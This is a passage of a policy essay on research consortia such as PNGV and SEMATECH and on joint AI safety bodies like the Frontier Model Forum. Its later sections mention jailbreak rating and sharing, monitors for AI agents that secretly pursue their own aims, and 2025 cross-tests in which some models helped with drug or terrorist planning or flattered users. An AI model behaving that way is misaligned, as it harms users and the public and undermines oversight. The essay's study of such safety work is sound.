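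The companies did not see a market developing for fuel-efficient cars. They told GAO that petrol was too cheap for Americans to look for them and that buyers increasingly wanted larger vehicles. By 2001 sport utility vehicles, vans and pickups made up 46 percent of new light-vehicle sales, yet PNGV's main target was still a family saloon.

Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, thought the target had also led the engineers to the wrong technology. He argued in ACCESS Magazine in 2001 that new technologies nearly always enter at the expensive end of a market, whereas PNGV required an affordable mid-market car. The car also had to go as far on a tank as an ordinary one, which ruled out small electric cars for city use, even though most American households with a car had a second one for longer trips. When the partners chose their technologies in 1997,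 they used a projected emissions standard weaker than California's existing rules. Those conditions favored diesel hybrids. Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen without burning it, were cleaner but further from ready, and Sperling thought PNGV had neglected them.

Some of this is hindsight, as Sperling acknowledged. Nearly everyone thought the goals reasonable in 1993. But Toyota was selling a hybrid by the end of 1997, and PNGV had no good way to reconsider its plans.

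The review panel took the goals as given and measured progress towards them, so a good review meant that the engineers were making progress but was little evidence that the car was worth building. The panel did not comment on the goals themselves until its seventh report, in 2001.

In 1999, however, the National Research Council's panel warned that the government agencies in PNGV were each pursuing their own aims without considering how emissions limits, fuel choice and engine choice affected one another. It wanted the partnership's leaders to coordinate these policies. Two years later, the panel knew of no substantive discussion of whether the country should put lower fuel use ahead of tighter emissions limits.

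The partnership struggled partly because nobody was in charge. An early review, the National Research Council's *PNGV Response to the Phase 1 Report*, found that the government's programme office was little more than an information office and that its manager had very limited influence over priorities. The panel had wanted the carmakers to form one design team under a single technical director. When the carmakers decided to build separate, proprietary cars, the panel thought they needed a director even more.

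### The Prius and the Insight

Toyota, which did not belong to PNGV, put the Prius on sale in Japan in December 1997, two years before the first of PNGV's concept cars appeared. The Prius reached the United States in the summer of 2000 at just over $20,000. Honda, also outside PNGV, was already selling its own hybrid there, the Insight, for about $19,000. Both companies soon had long waiting lists.

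Neither the Prius nor the Insight would have met PNGV's target. Toyota estimated that the Prius could get 66 miles per gallon, but only in typical Japanese driving, and it was smaller and more expensive than a conventional mid-sized saloon. The Insight could get up to 70 but had only two seats. GM's and Ford's engineers were trying to build a full-sized family car with similar or better fuel economy, which was harder.

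Sperling considered the comparison the best indirect test of PNGV, since the companies kept the direct evidence confidential. Toyota was about half the size of GM or Ford, yet it was selling hybrids six years before either planned to. But it was also spending heavily. In 1996 it said that about half of its $1.6 billion annual research budget, or $800 million, was going to alternative fuels and new kinds of engine and motor. The three American companies together reported $980 million for PNGV-related research in 1999. The figures may not cover the same kinds of work, but Toyota seems to have made the larger commitment for its size.

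Toyota also had a better home market for the car. Petrol cost more in Japan and buyers there were already more interested in small vehicles, as American carmakers told GAO. The Prius is therefore stronger evidence against PNGV's choice of target than against its research. Toyota showed that a company could sell a less ambitious petrol hybrid while the Americans were still trying to build a car that met the target.

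PNGV may deserve some credit for the Prius. Sperling argued that its greatest effect was to frighten companies outside it, which feared that a partnership between the world's richest country and three of the largest carmakers would dominate the industry. European and Japanese companies formed their own research alliances, Toyota and Honda brought their hybrids forward, and Daimler-Benz started a large fuel-cell programme. The American companies then had to respond, so Ford bought into Daimler's fuel-cell alliance, GM expanded its own fuel-cell work, and both announced hybrid sport utility vehicles. Sperling called this a "boomerang effect".

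The order of events fits this account. Sperling also reported that many European and Japanese executives readily conceded that PNGV had prompted them to invest more. But he did not name them, and executives may find it convenient to say that a foreign government's programme forced their company to act. The Japanese companies also had other reasons to develop hybrids, including expensive petrol at home and rules in California, New York and Massachusetts that required carmakers to offer zero-emission vehicles. PNGV probably sped up some foreign projects, but the evidence does not show that Toyota needed it to develop the Prius.

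If Sperling was right, the partnership worked mainly by making foreign carmakers feel threatened, which would be an odd result for a programme whose first goal was to make American manufacturers more competitive.

### How PNGV became FreedomCAR

In its 2001 review, the National Research Council recommended that the partners refine PNGV's goals. It thought the partnership had established a valuable way for government and industry to work together, and did not recommend ending it. Meanwhile, the new Bush administration was proposing to cut the Energy Department's PNGV budget to $100 million, after an initial proposal of about $147 million.

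On 9 January 2002 the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that PNGV would be replaced by FreedomCAR, a partnership with the same three carmakers. FreedomCAR would concentrate on hydrogen fuel cells and drop the production prototypes due in 2004. In *Updating Automotive Research*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Sperling pointed out that little else changed. The structure and managers stayed nearly the same, and fuel cells' share of the Energy Department's PNGV money had already risen from about 15 percent in the mid-1990s to about 30 percent in 2001.

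The reviewers had given a good reason to drop the prototypes. According to Sperling, in their final review they called building them inappropriate for a joint, pre-competitive programme, because the design and timing of a new model are too close to each company's core business. As the research succeeded and hybrids and fuel cells looked likely to become important products, the problem grew, and the companies put up internal barriers to keep their best work out of the partnership.

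It is unclear whether the carmakers asked for the change. They immediately endorsed FreedomCAR's proposed technical targets, and the new programme freed them from building an expensive prototype for which they saw no market. But the administration announced the change, and it had its own reasons to want to replace Bill Clinton's programme.

Headlines about FreedomCAR were largely sceptical, and the trade magazine Automotive News warned that it needed firm milestones. Sperling, however, considered the programme an overdue correction. Fuel cells were far enough from the market for government money to make a difference, whereas Toyota and Honda were already selling hybrids.

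Garman, in *Case Study*, treats PNGV, FreedomCAR and the U.S. DRIVE partnership that followed in 2011 as a single partnership that gradually changed its emphasis. The later versions dropped the goal of a single "supercar" and worked on parts that companies could use in many vehicles. Garman reports that the cost of lithium-ion batteries for vehicles fell by more than half from 2008 to 2012, as did the cost of vehicle fuel cells from 2006 to 2012, and he attributes much of this to the partnerships' research. PNGV had ended years earlier, so it can account for only part of these savings. Garman also concedes that the technologies might have emerged without any partnership.

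### Whether the research took the place of regulation

Critics on the left and right called PNGV corporate welfare. Common Dreams' *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles Is Corporate Welfare* (2000) described it as one of the most unnecessary corporate giveaways of recent times. Sperling thought this criticism largely unfounded, because the carmakers' share of the federal money had fallen from about a third to less than 1 percent by 2001. He worried more about the carmakers' control over the rest of the money. Until mid-1996, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory received its government money for fuel-cell research through a subcontract from General Motors.

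A more serious objection is that the partnership helped the carmakers avoid stricter rules. Federal fuel-economy standards set a minimum for the average miles per gallon of the cars each company sells. *Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*, a statement of the programme's aims, anticipated breakthroughs that could make "traditional regulatory interventions irrelevant". Robert Chapman, who had been the government's technical head, later wrote that the industry's main motive was to avoid federal standards for fuel efficiency and emissions. He was describing the other side's motives, but he had worked closely with the companies and was not hostile to the partnership.

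This was public knowledge, and some people thought it was a good idea. The National Research Council panel argued that rules requiring new technology can force companies to sell it before they know whether it is reliable. If the rules also make new cars more expensive, people buy fewer of them and keep their old ones longer. On this view, a successful partnership would cut fuel use without these problems.

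Whether PNGV held off stricter rules is harder to establish. When GM's Christine Sloane described the partnership to a workshop, Christopher Hill of George Mason University said it had prevented any increase in fuel-economy standards for seven years. Sloane answered his question about trucks but did not respond to this claim. The standards might have stayed the same without PNGV. New American vehicles had become no more efficient in the decade before it, and the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had campaigned for less government.

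Belonging to PNGV did not stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating the carmakers' emissions. Midway through the programme, the agency adopted the Tier 2 standards, even though they threatened the diesel engine that all three companies had chosen. PNGV was probably more useful to the industry in the argument over fuel economy, where the companies could say that they were already working on a much better car.

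Joint research can also help regulators. An audience member at Sloane's workshop recalled that carmakers had often called a standard impossible and then met it. Sloane replied that PNGV had let the government see how the technology was developing and check its own view of the difficulties. But this openness also gives companies a reason to hold back, since a regulator may require whatever they show to be possible. Sperling quotes Roger Smith, then head of General Motors, who unveiled an electric car in 1990 and asked, "You guys aren't going to make us build that car, are you?"

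Sperling thought it might be impossible to tell whether PNGV had undermined regulation. But he argued that FreedomCAR could not justify a delay in tightening the standards, because he did not expect fuel-cell cars to reduce the country's fuel consumption noticeably before 2015. Garman, who defends the partnerships, agrees that regulation remains necessary because it makes carmakers go well beyond what they do in joint research.

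### What the Japanese consortia show

SEMATECH and PNGV are only two cases, both unusually prominent. Japan's government sponsored many more consortia, enough to compare statistically. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that frequent participation led firms to spend more on research and get more out of it. Part of the gain came from greater spillovers within the consortia.

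Japanese firms in the consortia spent more on research, perhaps because the joint projects made their own research more worthwhile. Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to spend less.

Japan's consortia may have increased patenting substantially. A simple comparison in Branstetter and Sakakibara's supplementary results implies that frequent participants applied for about 23 percent more Japanese patents than other firms with the same research spending. This probably overstates the consortia's effect, because better firms may have joined more consortia.

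In a later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) examined which consortia worked best. They tried to cover every cooperative project between companies that the Japanese government helped to form from 1980 to 1992, and could match about 145 consortia to data on the member firms. The sample begins too late to include the famous VLSI Project. The consortia's total budgets ranged from 131 million yen to about 265 billion yen, in 1990 prices.

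To measure results, the economists worked with the Japanese Patent Office to match each consortium's technical goals to patent categories. They then counted how many patents each member applied for in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared the trend with that of similar firms outside it. Suppose members' applications rise from 100 to 130 a year while the outsiders' rise from 100 to 110. Members would probably have gained 10 without the consortium, so only the other 20 count as its possible effect. The economists also allowed for research spending and for how strong each firm already was in the field, so any remaining increase would mean that members' research had become more productive, not just that they had done more of it.

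Patents are an imperfect measure because many are worth little, so Branstetter and Sakakibara also counted patents that the firms obtained in the United States. Japanese firms usually sought U.S. patents only for their most promising ideas, because they had to translate and rewrite each application.

Before 1990 the Japanese government had many of the patents from these projects assigned to the consortium itself, so counting only the firms' own patents misses some of the results. The rule could also have tempted members to save their best ideas for their own laboratories.

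Three characteristics stood out in the results.

- Consortia did better when members could learn a lot from one another. The economists judged this by how close the firms were in the technologies they worked on.
- They tended to do worse when members competed in the same product markets, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.
- They seemed to work best when they did basic research. This rests on ratings by participants, which were available for only 53 consortia.

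These results broadly agree with the economic models. The Japanese consortia were also easier to run than PNGV, because officials often brought together firms that were not direct rivals. On average, a member shared only about 17 percent of its product markets with another member, whereas Ford, GM and Chrysler sold the same kinds of car to the same customers. The three carmakers could learn from one another, but under PNGV they were expected to move from shared research to prototypes of a product on which they would compete.

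SEMATECH fits the Japanese pattern less well. Some of its members hardly competed, and they had much to learn from one another about manufacturing. But most of its research was meant to be useful within three years, and members kept funding the consortium after the subsidy ended. Rivals may therefore be willing to share research on equipment they all buy from the same suppliers, as well as basic research.

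## The joint bodies for AI safety that exist or are planned

AI developers already do some safety work together, but they have nothing like SEMATECH's laboratory in Austin, where rivals' engineers worked side by side on a shared budget. A government consortium has several hundred members, and an industry forum has six. In 2025, two companies ran safety tests on each other's models. Three companies are now planning a body to set safety standards, which is a different task from joint research.

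### The government's consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in late 2023. In February 2024 it named more than 200 members, including the leading AI developers, universities and non-profit groups. The consortium supported the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST that tested advanced models. NIST now says the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations.

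Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a common type of contract between federal laboratories and outside organisations. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models. By law, the federal side can supply staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give its partners money, so members receive no federal grants like SEMATECH's.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, an organisation must name every employee who helps, even informally, and a new person cannot start until both sides have signed an amendment to the agreement. Members may describe the consortium in public only in fixed wording, and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance.

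The consortium's results are meant for everyone, but they are hard to tell apart from NIST's own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members, joined the consortium as a founding member. When NIST drafted guidance that year on the misuse of powerful models, the forum submitted its views as a public comment, which any outsider could have done. The consortium seems to have been more useful for helping NIST consult many organisations than for joint research.

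The consortium's purpose then changed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety from the skills it wanted from them and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's page *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when it became the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members.

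Its main subjects are now innovation, adoption and the measurement of AI systems, and it also promotes American technology. It still does some safety work. One of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another studies problems such as models that leak sensitive information or are easy to attack. But NIST described the chemical and biological group as a restart, and in July it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so much of the work had evidently slowed or stopped.

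The government's closest dealings with AI developers take place outside the consortium. CAISI tests models itself, and Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to CAISI. The consortium is open to any organisation with relevant skills, including foreign ones, so a developer would be unwise to discuss the weaknesses of an unreleased model there.

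### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum looks more like SEMATECH, because its members are large companies that compete with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. xAI is not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* terms require a company to be able to develop or deploy the most capable models at scale. The company must have a safety review process that could delay or stop a release, and must support safety research, including tests by outsiders. It must also take part in the forum's activities and help pay for the forum's safety work for at least three years. A board of representatives from the member companies oversees the forum's staff.

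The Frontier Model Forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). SEMATECH spent $3 million in less than a week. Members' fees fund the forum, so members paid about $500,000 each on average in 2025. That is half of what SEMATECH charged its smallest members in the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation. Administration accounted for more than a third of the forum's spending in both years.

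The Frontier Model Forum is too small to run a laboratory, so it brings together experts from its members and elsewhere and publishes what they can agree on. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Many concern how to test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and what results should worry a developer. The documents are public, so companies outside the forum can use them for free.

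One recent project is a severity scale for *jailbreaks*, techniques that reliably get a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the scale, which applies to jailbreaks that could help hackers. The scale combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Without a shared scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on less dangerous ones.

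SEMATECH's common methods for testing equipment served a similar purpose, but they had the advantage that engineers had run tens of thousands of wafers through the machines. The forum still has to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. It is taking comments on the first version until 21 December 2026.

### The AI Safety Fund

The forum also funds outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies set up the fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The forum gives the fund's size as $12 million. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum then took over.

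The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The total is about $9.2 million, an average of $400,000 per grant. The forum has said that it allocated more than $10 million, but that figure may include other grants or the cost of running the fund. At most about $2.8 million remains, which the forum intends to spend on a few narrow projects.

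One early grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The research group SecureBio developed it and made it available to AI companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grant paid for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons. By the end of 2025 the forum had not released them, because it was reviewing whether people could use them to cause harm.

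The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which was building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. Other grantees were working on biological hazards, hacking and groups of interacting AI agents.

The fund is more like the Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chipmakers paid for university research, than like SEMATECH. The companies give money and get results that others can often use too, but their own engineers don't have to work together.

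### What the forum's members tell each other

The forum's most unusual achievement is an agreement that its members signed in March 2025 to share information about dangers in their models. It covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats from people trying to break into a model or manipulate it
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or acting without human control

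The agreement is voluntary, so no member has to report anything, but it limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The permitted uses in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) all concern safety or security. For example, a member could use a jailbreak that a rival reported to test or strengthen its own safeguards, but not to make its model more attractive to customers. This limit may be hard to enforce, since engineers can't easily forget what they have learned about another company's model when they work on a product.

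Members have used the agreement, but little is known about how much. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The forum, which wants more companies to join, says that this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but has given no examples or numbers. Much more is known about what SEMATECH's members gained, because Congress's auditors interviewed them and their suppliers.

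The clearest reported use of the forum also protects its members' business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation. Such copying is partly a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It is also a commercial threat to all three companies, much as foreign competition was to the chipmakers. Meserole's evidence about antitrust fears suggests that these exchanges have been limited.

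Information about weaknesses goes only to the forum's members. In early 2026 the forum said it intended to try sharing it with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. Some secrecy makes sense, because a jailbreak that helps a developer fix its model would also help an attacker.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to keep them from interfering with the tests. The companies did not create a joint team or budget. Both published their results on 27 August.

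Anthropic looked mainly for signs that a model might act against its users or help them do harm. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and in simulated conversations they were much more willing to help with tasks such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily, with o3 the main exception.

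OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

These results show why outside tests are useful, since Anthropic's published criticism of GPT-4o carries more weight than a boast about its own model would. But the results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests largely on them, and many of the test situations were artificial. The results were also slightly out of date when they appeared, because both companies had released newer models earlier that month.

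The exchange depended on goodwill. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken Anthropic's terms of use. OpenAI said the withdrawal was unrelated to the safety tests. Researchers at both companies hoped to repeat the exercise, but they had no agreement to do so, and the companies do not appear to have published a second round.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though only ones already released. SEMATECH had no real equivalent to this, because its members jointly tested the chipmaking equipment they bought but not their own chips.

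### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would decide how developers should test and report on their models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American standards organisation on 14 July 2026. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the organisation would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power, so most of its money would probably have to come from the industry.

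Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. It can do this because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm it expels can't stay in that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

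The AI companies at first wanted the government to take part. In July, three researchers wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled because a draft executive order could not win enough support within the administration.

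The industry was divided as well. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) mentions reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so a company may be willing to share safety information with rivals but not to let them help set its rules. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which belongs to neither group, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

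On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the body would support independent safety tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting accidents, and decide who was qualified to audit models and their developers. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards.

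At the end of September, the working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI does at present. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. The companies had not said what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

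Without a law behind it, the authority would lack the main source of FINRA's power. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad report, and keep selling its models. The authority might still have some influence if large customers or insurers insisted on its approval, but the companies would have to bring that about themselves.

### Why setting standards is different from doing research

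The winegrowers who hired a plant scientist to fight mildew might also agree on a limit for fungicide in their wine and pay an inspector to visit every vineyard. The scientist's work is useful to the growers, but the inspector may stop them from selling their wine.

The growers who stay out therefore cause different problems. If a neighbour copies the treatment without paying for the scientist, that is unfair, but the treatment still works. A neighbour who avoids the inspector can keep using cheap, heavy doses of fungicide and undercut everyone else. A research consortium can be useful with only some of an industry's firms, but the firms that most need a standards body have the strongest reason not to join it.

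Members also have less reason to be candid with an inspector. A grower with a bad outbreak wants the scientist to see it, but may hide it from someone who can close the vineyard. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that AI companies will share less with each other if telling other companies about a problem could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. The forum explained in its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that it stays out of mandatory incident reporting. The new authority, by contrast, would write rules for such reports.

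Research and setting standards overlap. A standard for testing AI models is useful only if research has shown which tests work, and SEMATECH's research led its members to adopt common methods. But chipmakers did not need SEMATECH's approval to sell chips.

A fourth body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is mainly concerned with security. It started on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members a week later, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. It has proposed a confidential channel for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

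### Which of SEMATECH's parts they have

The table compares the other bodies and the 2025 tests with the main parts of SEMATECH.

| Part of SEMATECH | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | Expertise, data and other help | Yes | No | Industry funding likely |
| Federal matching funds | No, only NIST's own resources | No | No | No |
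| Shared laboratory | No | No | No | Undecided whether it will test models |
| Engineers on loan | No, named staff take part | No, experts attend meetings | No | Not announced |
| Early access for members | No | Yes, to information about dangers | No, results published | Not announced |
| Commitment to stay | Agreement with NIST | At least three years | No | Not announced |

The forum shares the most features with SEMATECH, but some of them work differently. SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving. The forum instead asks for a three-year commitment on joining, which would have ended for its founders in July 2026 if the same condition applied to them. SEMATECH's rules on early access expired after a year or two, while the forum has set no date for releasing what its members tell each other.

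The largest gap is that none of the AI bodies has members' engineers working together as SEMATECH's assignees did. People from AI companies meet at the forum's workshops and write guidance together, but then return to separate laboratories. The 2025 tests involved more practical work, but each company's researchers still worked separately and compared results afterwards.

The AI Safety Fund comes closest to the vertical research that became SEMATECH's main activity. SecureBio and Apollo Research supply tests and monitoring methods that several developers can use, similar to how toolmakers supplied machines to all the chipmakers. But in 1991 alone, SEMATECH spent roughly 14 times as much on projects with equipment makers as the fund has paid out in its two rounds of grants.

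## Which features would carry over to rival AI developers

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has made the most direct call for a "SEMATECH for AI" in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum. Safety is only a small part of the plan. The consortium would study alternatives to today's language models, develop tests of what models can do, and advance the technology so that America keeps pace with foreign rivals. It would use private money, share its results widely and close once it had done its job. Frazier is a little too generous to SEMATECH, treating Intel's yearly investment of $17 million as its total.

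*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also concentrates on capability. It proposes that countries behind the leaders pool their data, computing infrastructure and research to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would do only safety research, patterned on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and computing power and study companies' AI models under agreements with them.

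In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, combines the two aims in a plan for a "CERN for AI". He wants companies and countries to start by designing very secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research and agree on how to build more capable models safely. They would combine their engineers and computing power only after these steps, to build AI well beyond human intelligence and share the benefits around the world.

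A research consortium could take on the security and safety work alone. Building the models together would merge the members' main business, and SEMATECH never attempted a merger of that kind. Brundage expects the safety work to create "soft pressure" towards that merger, so a developer that joined only for the safety research might find it hard to stay out of joint model-building.

### Which safety research rivals could share

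Chipmakers could share manufacturing research because they competed on the chips themselves. AI safety research is harder to separate from the product, since it may reveal how a company builds its models or make those models more useful.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of cooperation between rival countries: it could advance dangerous abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let someone do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They concluded that rivals could more easily work together on shared protocols and verification (methods for checking claims about an AI system) than on research infrastructure or evaluations. Companies face much the same risks, though they worry more about trade secrets and less about military ones.

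*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, also names "areas of mutual interest", including some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information. It relies on Bucknall and colleagues for its list of areas, so it is not independent support. But its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, writing in a personal capacity, which suggests that at least some researchers inside rival companies find cooperation in these areas acceptable.

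The table applies this reasoning to companies. It starts with the research that looks easiest to share.

| Research | What sharing could reveal | Could it speed up capability? | Suitable for joint work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents and forms for reporting them | Very little | No | Yes |
| Methods for checking claims about a model | Little, if the parties agree what to check | Rarely | Yes |
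| Security standards | Little, if each company's own defences stay secret | No | Yes |
| General evaluation methods and software | Little | Slightly | Yes |
| Details of particular incidents | A model's weaknesses, sometimes product plans | Slightly | Yes, in confidence |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Ways to get more out of a model, or knowledge about weapons | Sometimes | With restrictions |
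| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | The design of a private model | Possibly | On public models, or in a secure facility |
| Training methods | How a company makes its models | Often | Rarely |

Evaluation takes up several rows because the risk of sharing depends on what is shared. To measure the most a model can do, a tester has to find ways of bringing out its best performance. One early method was to tell the model to "think step by step". Bucknall and colleagues note that this improved results on many tasks and that developers later built it into the instructions of some products. A company that shares such a method may therefore improve a rival's model. Sharing software for running tests is much less risky.

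On security, developers could similarly agree on how to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, and on how an outsider could check the protection, but they would be foolish to show one another their actual defences.

Interpretability is a harder case. Brundage observes that researchers mostly study it either on open models somewhat behind the best or inside the company that owns the model. A secure shared facility could give more researchers access to the best models, but it would require much more trust than a shared reporting form.

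Training methods are the hardest to share because they can have commercial value as well as safety value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. If the most important safety problems turn out to lie in training, a consortium that shares only tests and standards would help its members find those problems but not fix them.

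### Dues and public money

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, so SEMATECH's rate of 1 percent would cost it $500 million a year. That is two and a half times SEMATECH's annual budget, before adjusting for inflation, and more than 160 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. If SEMATECH's $15 million maximum applied, OpenAI would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue.

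SEMATECH capped each member's contribution at 7.5 percent of the budget. That cap would be too low for a consortium of leading AI developers because there are too few of them. Even if the government paid half the budget, covering the rest would take seven members paying the full 7.5 percent each.

The full 1 percent would probably give a new organisation more than it could spend well, as SEMATECH's surplus equipment suggests. A rate of 0.1 percent would bring in $50 million a year from a company of OpenAI's size. Members could raise the rate once they had agreed on projects that needed more.

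Revenue is also an awkward basis for dues when AI is only part of a company's business, as it is at Google. Computing power might be a better basis, because large safety experiments need it. Brundage suggests that one company might begin by contributing 1 percent of its computing power, wait for another to do the same, and then raise its share to 3 percent.

A consortium of rival AI developers would have few members, which makes joining less attractive because each pays a larger share. If three members split costs equally, a dollar of joint research must be worth more than 33 cents to each to justify joining, compared with about seven cents for an equal split among SEMATECH's 14 members. A dollar-for-dollar public match would lower the three-member threshold to about 17 cents.

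More seriously, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint project could discourage leading developers from doing their own safety research. Irwin and Klenow thought SEMATECH's members had cut their own research, which simply saved the chipmakers money. If AI developers did the same, each might spend less but end up with only as much safety knowledge as before. A consortium meant to make AI safer should therefore require members to maintain their own safety research as well as pay dues, and would need some way to check that they did.

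The argument for public money is stronger for AI safety research than it was for chips. SEMATECH's members kept much of the benefit of better manufacturing, whereas most of the people who would benefit from safer AI are neither developers nor their customers. The leading developers could afford $50 million a year without help, so the government would mainly be paying for influence. It could make its contribution conditional on publishing results or on studying dangers that matter little to the members commercially. The members should still pay at least half the bill so that the consortium, unlike Natcast, could survive without federal money.

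### Staff, suppliers and a shared plan

Borrowing engineers from member companies was one of SEMATECH's most useful practices, but it would be hard to copy. Lawfare describes AI developers competing for researchers with ever-growing pay packages, and a researcher on loan may know a training idea simple enough to explain over lunch. Loans may add less risk of leaks than they appear to, because researchers already move between companies so often that, as Brundage notes, secrets are hard to keep.

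Staff on loan could start by working on testing tools, incident reports and models already on the market. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests dual appointments, which would let researchers work on the joint project without leaving their companies. This might make it easier to recruit good people, which SEMATECH often found difficult. SEMATECH's promise not to hire assignees without their employer's consent is also worth copying. A general agreement among developers not to hire one another's staff, however, could break antitrust law.

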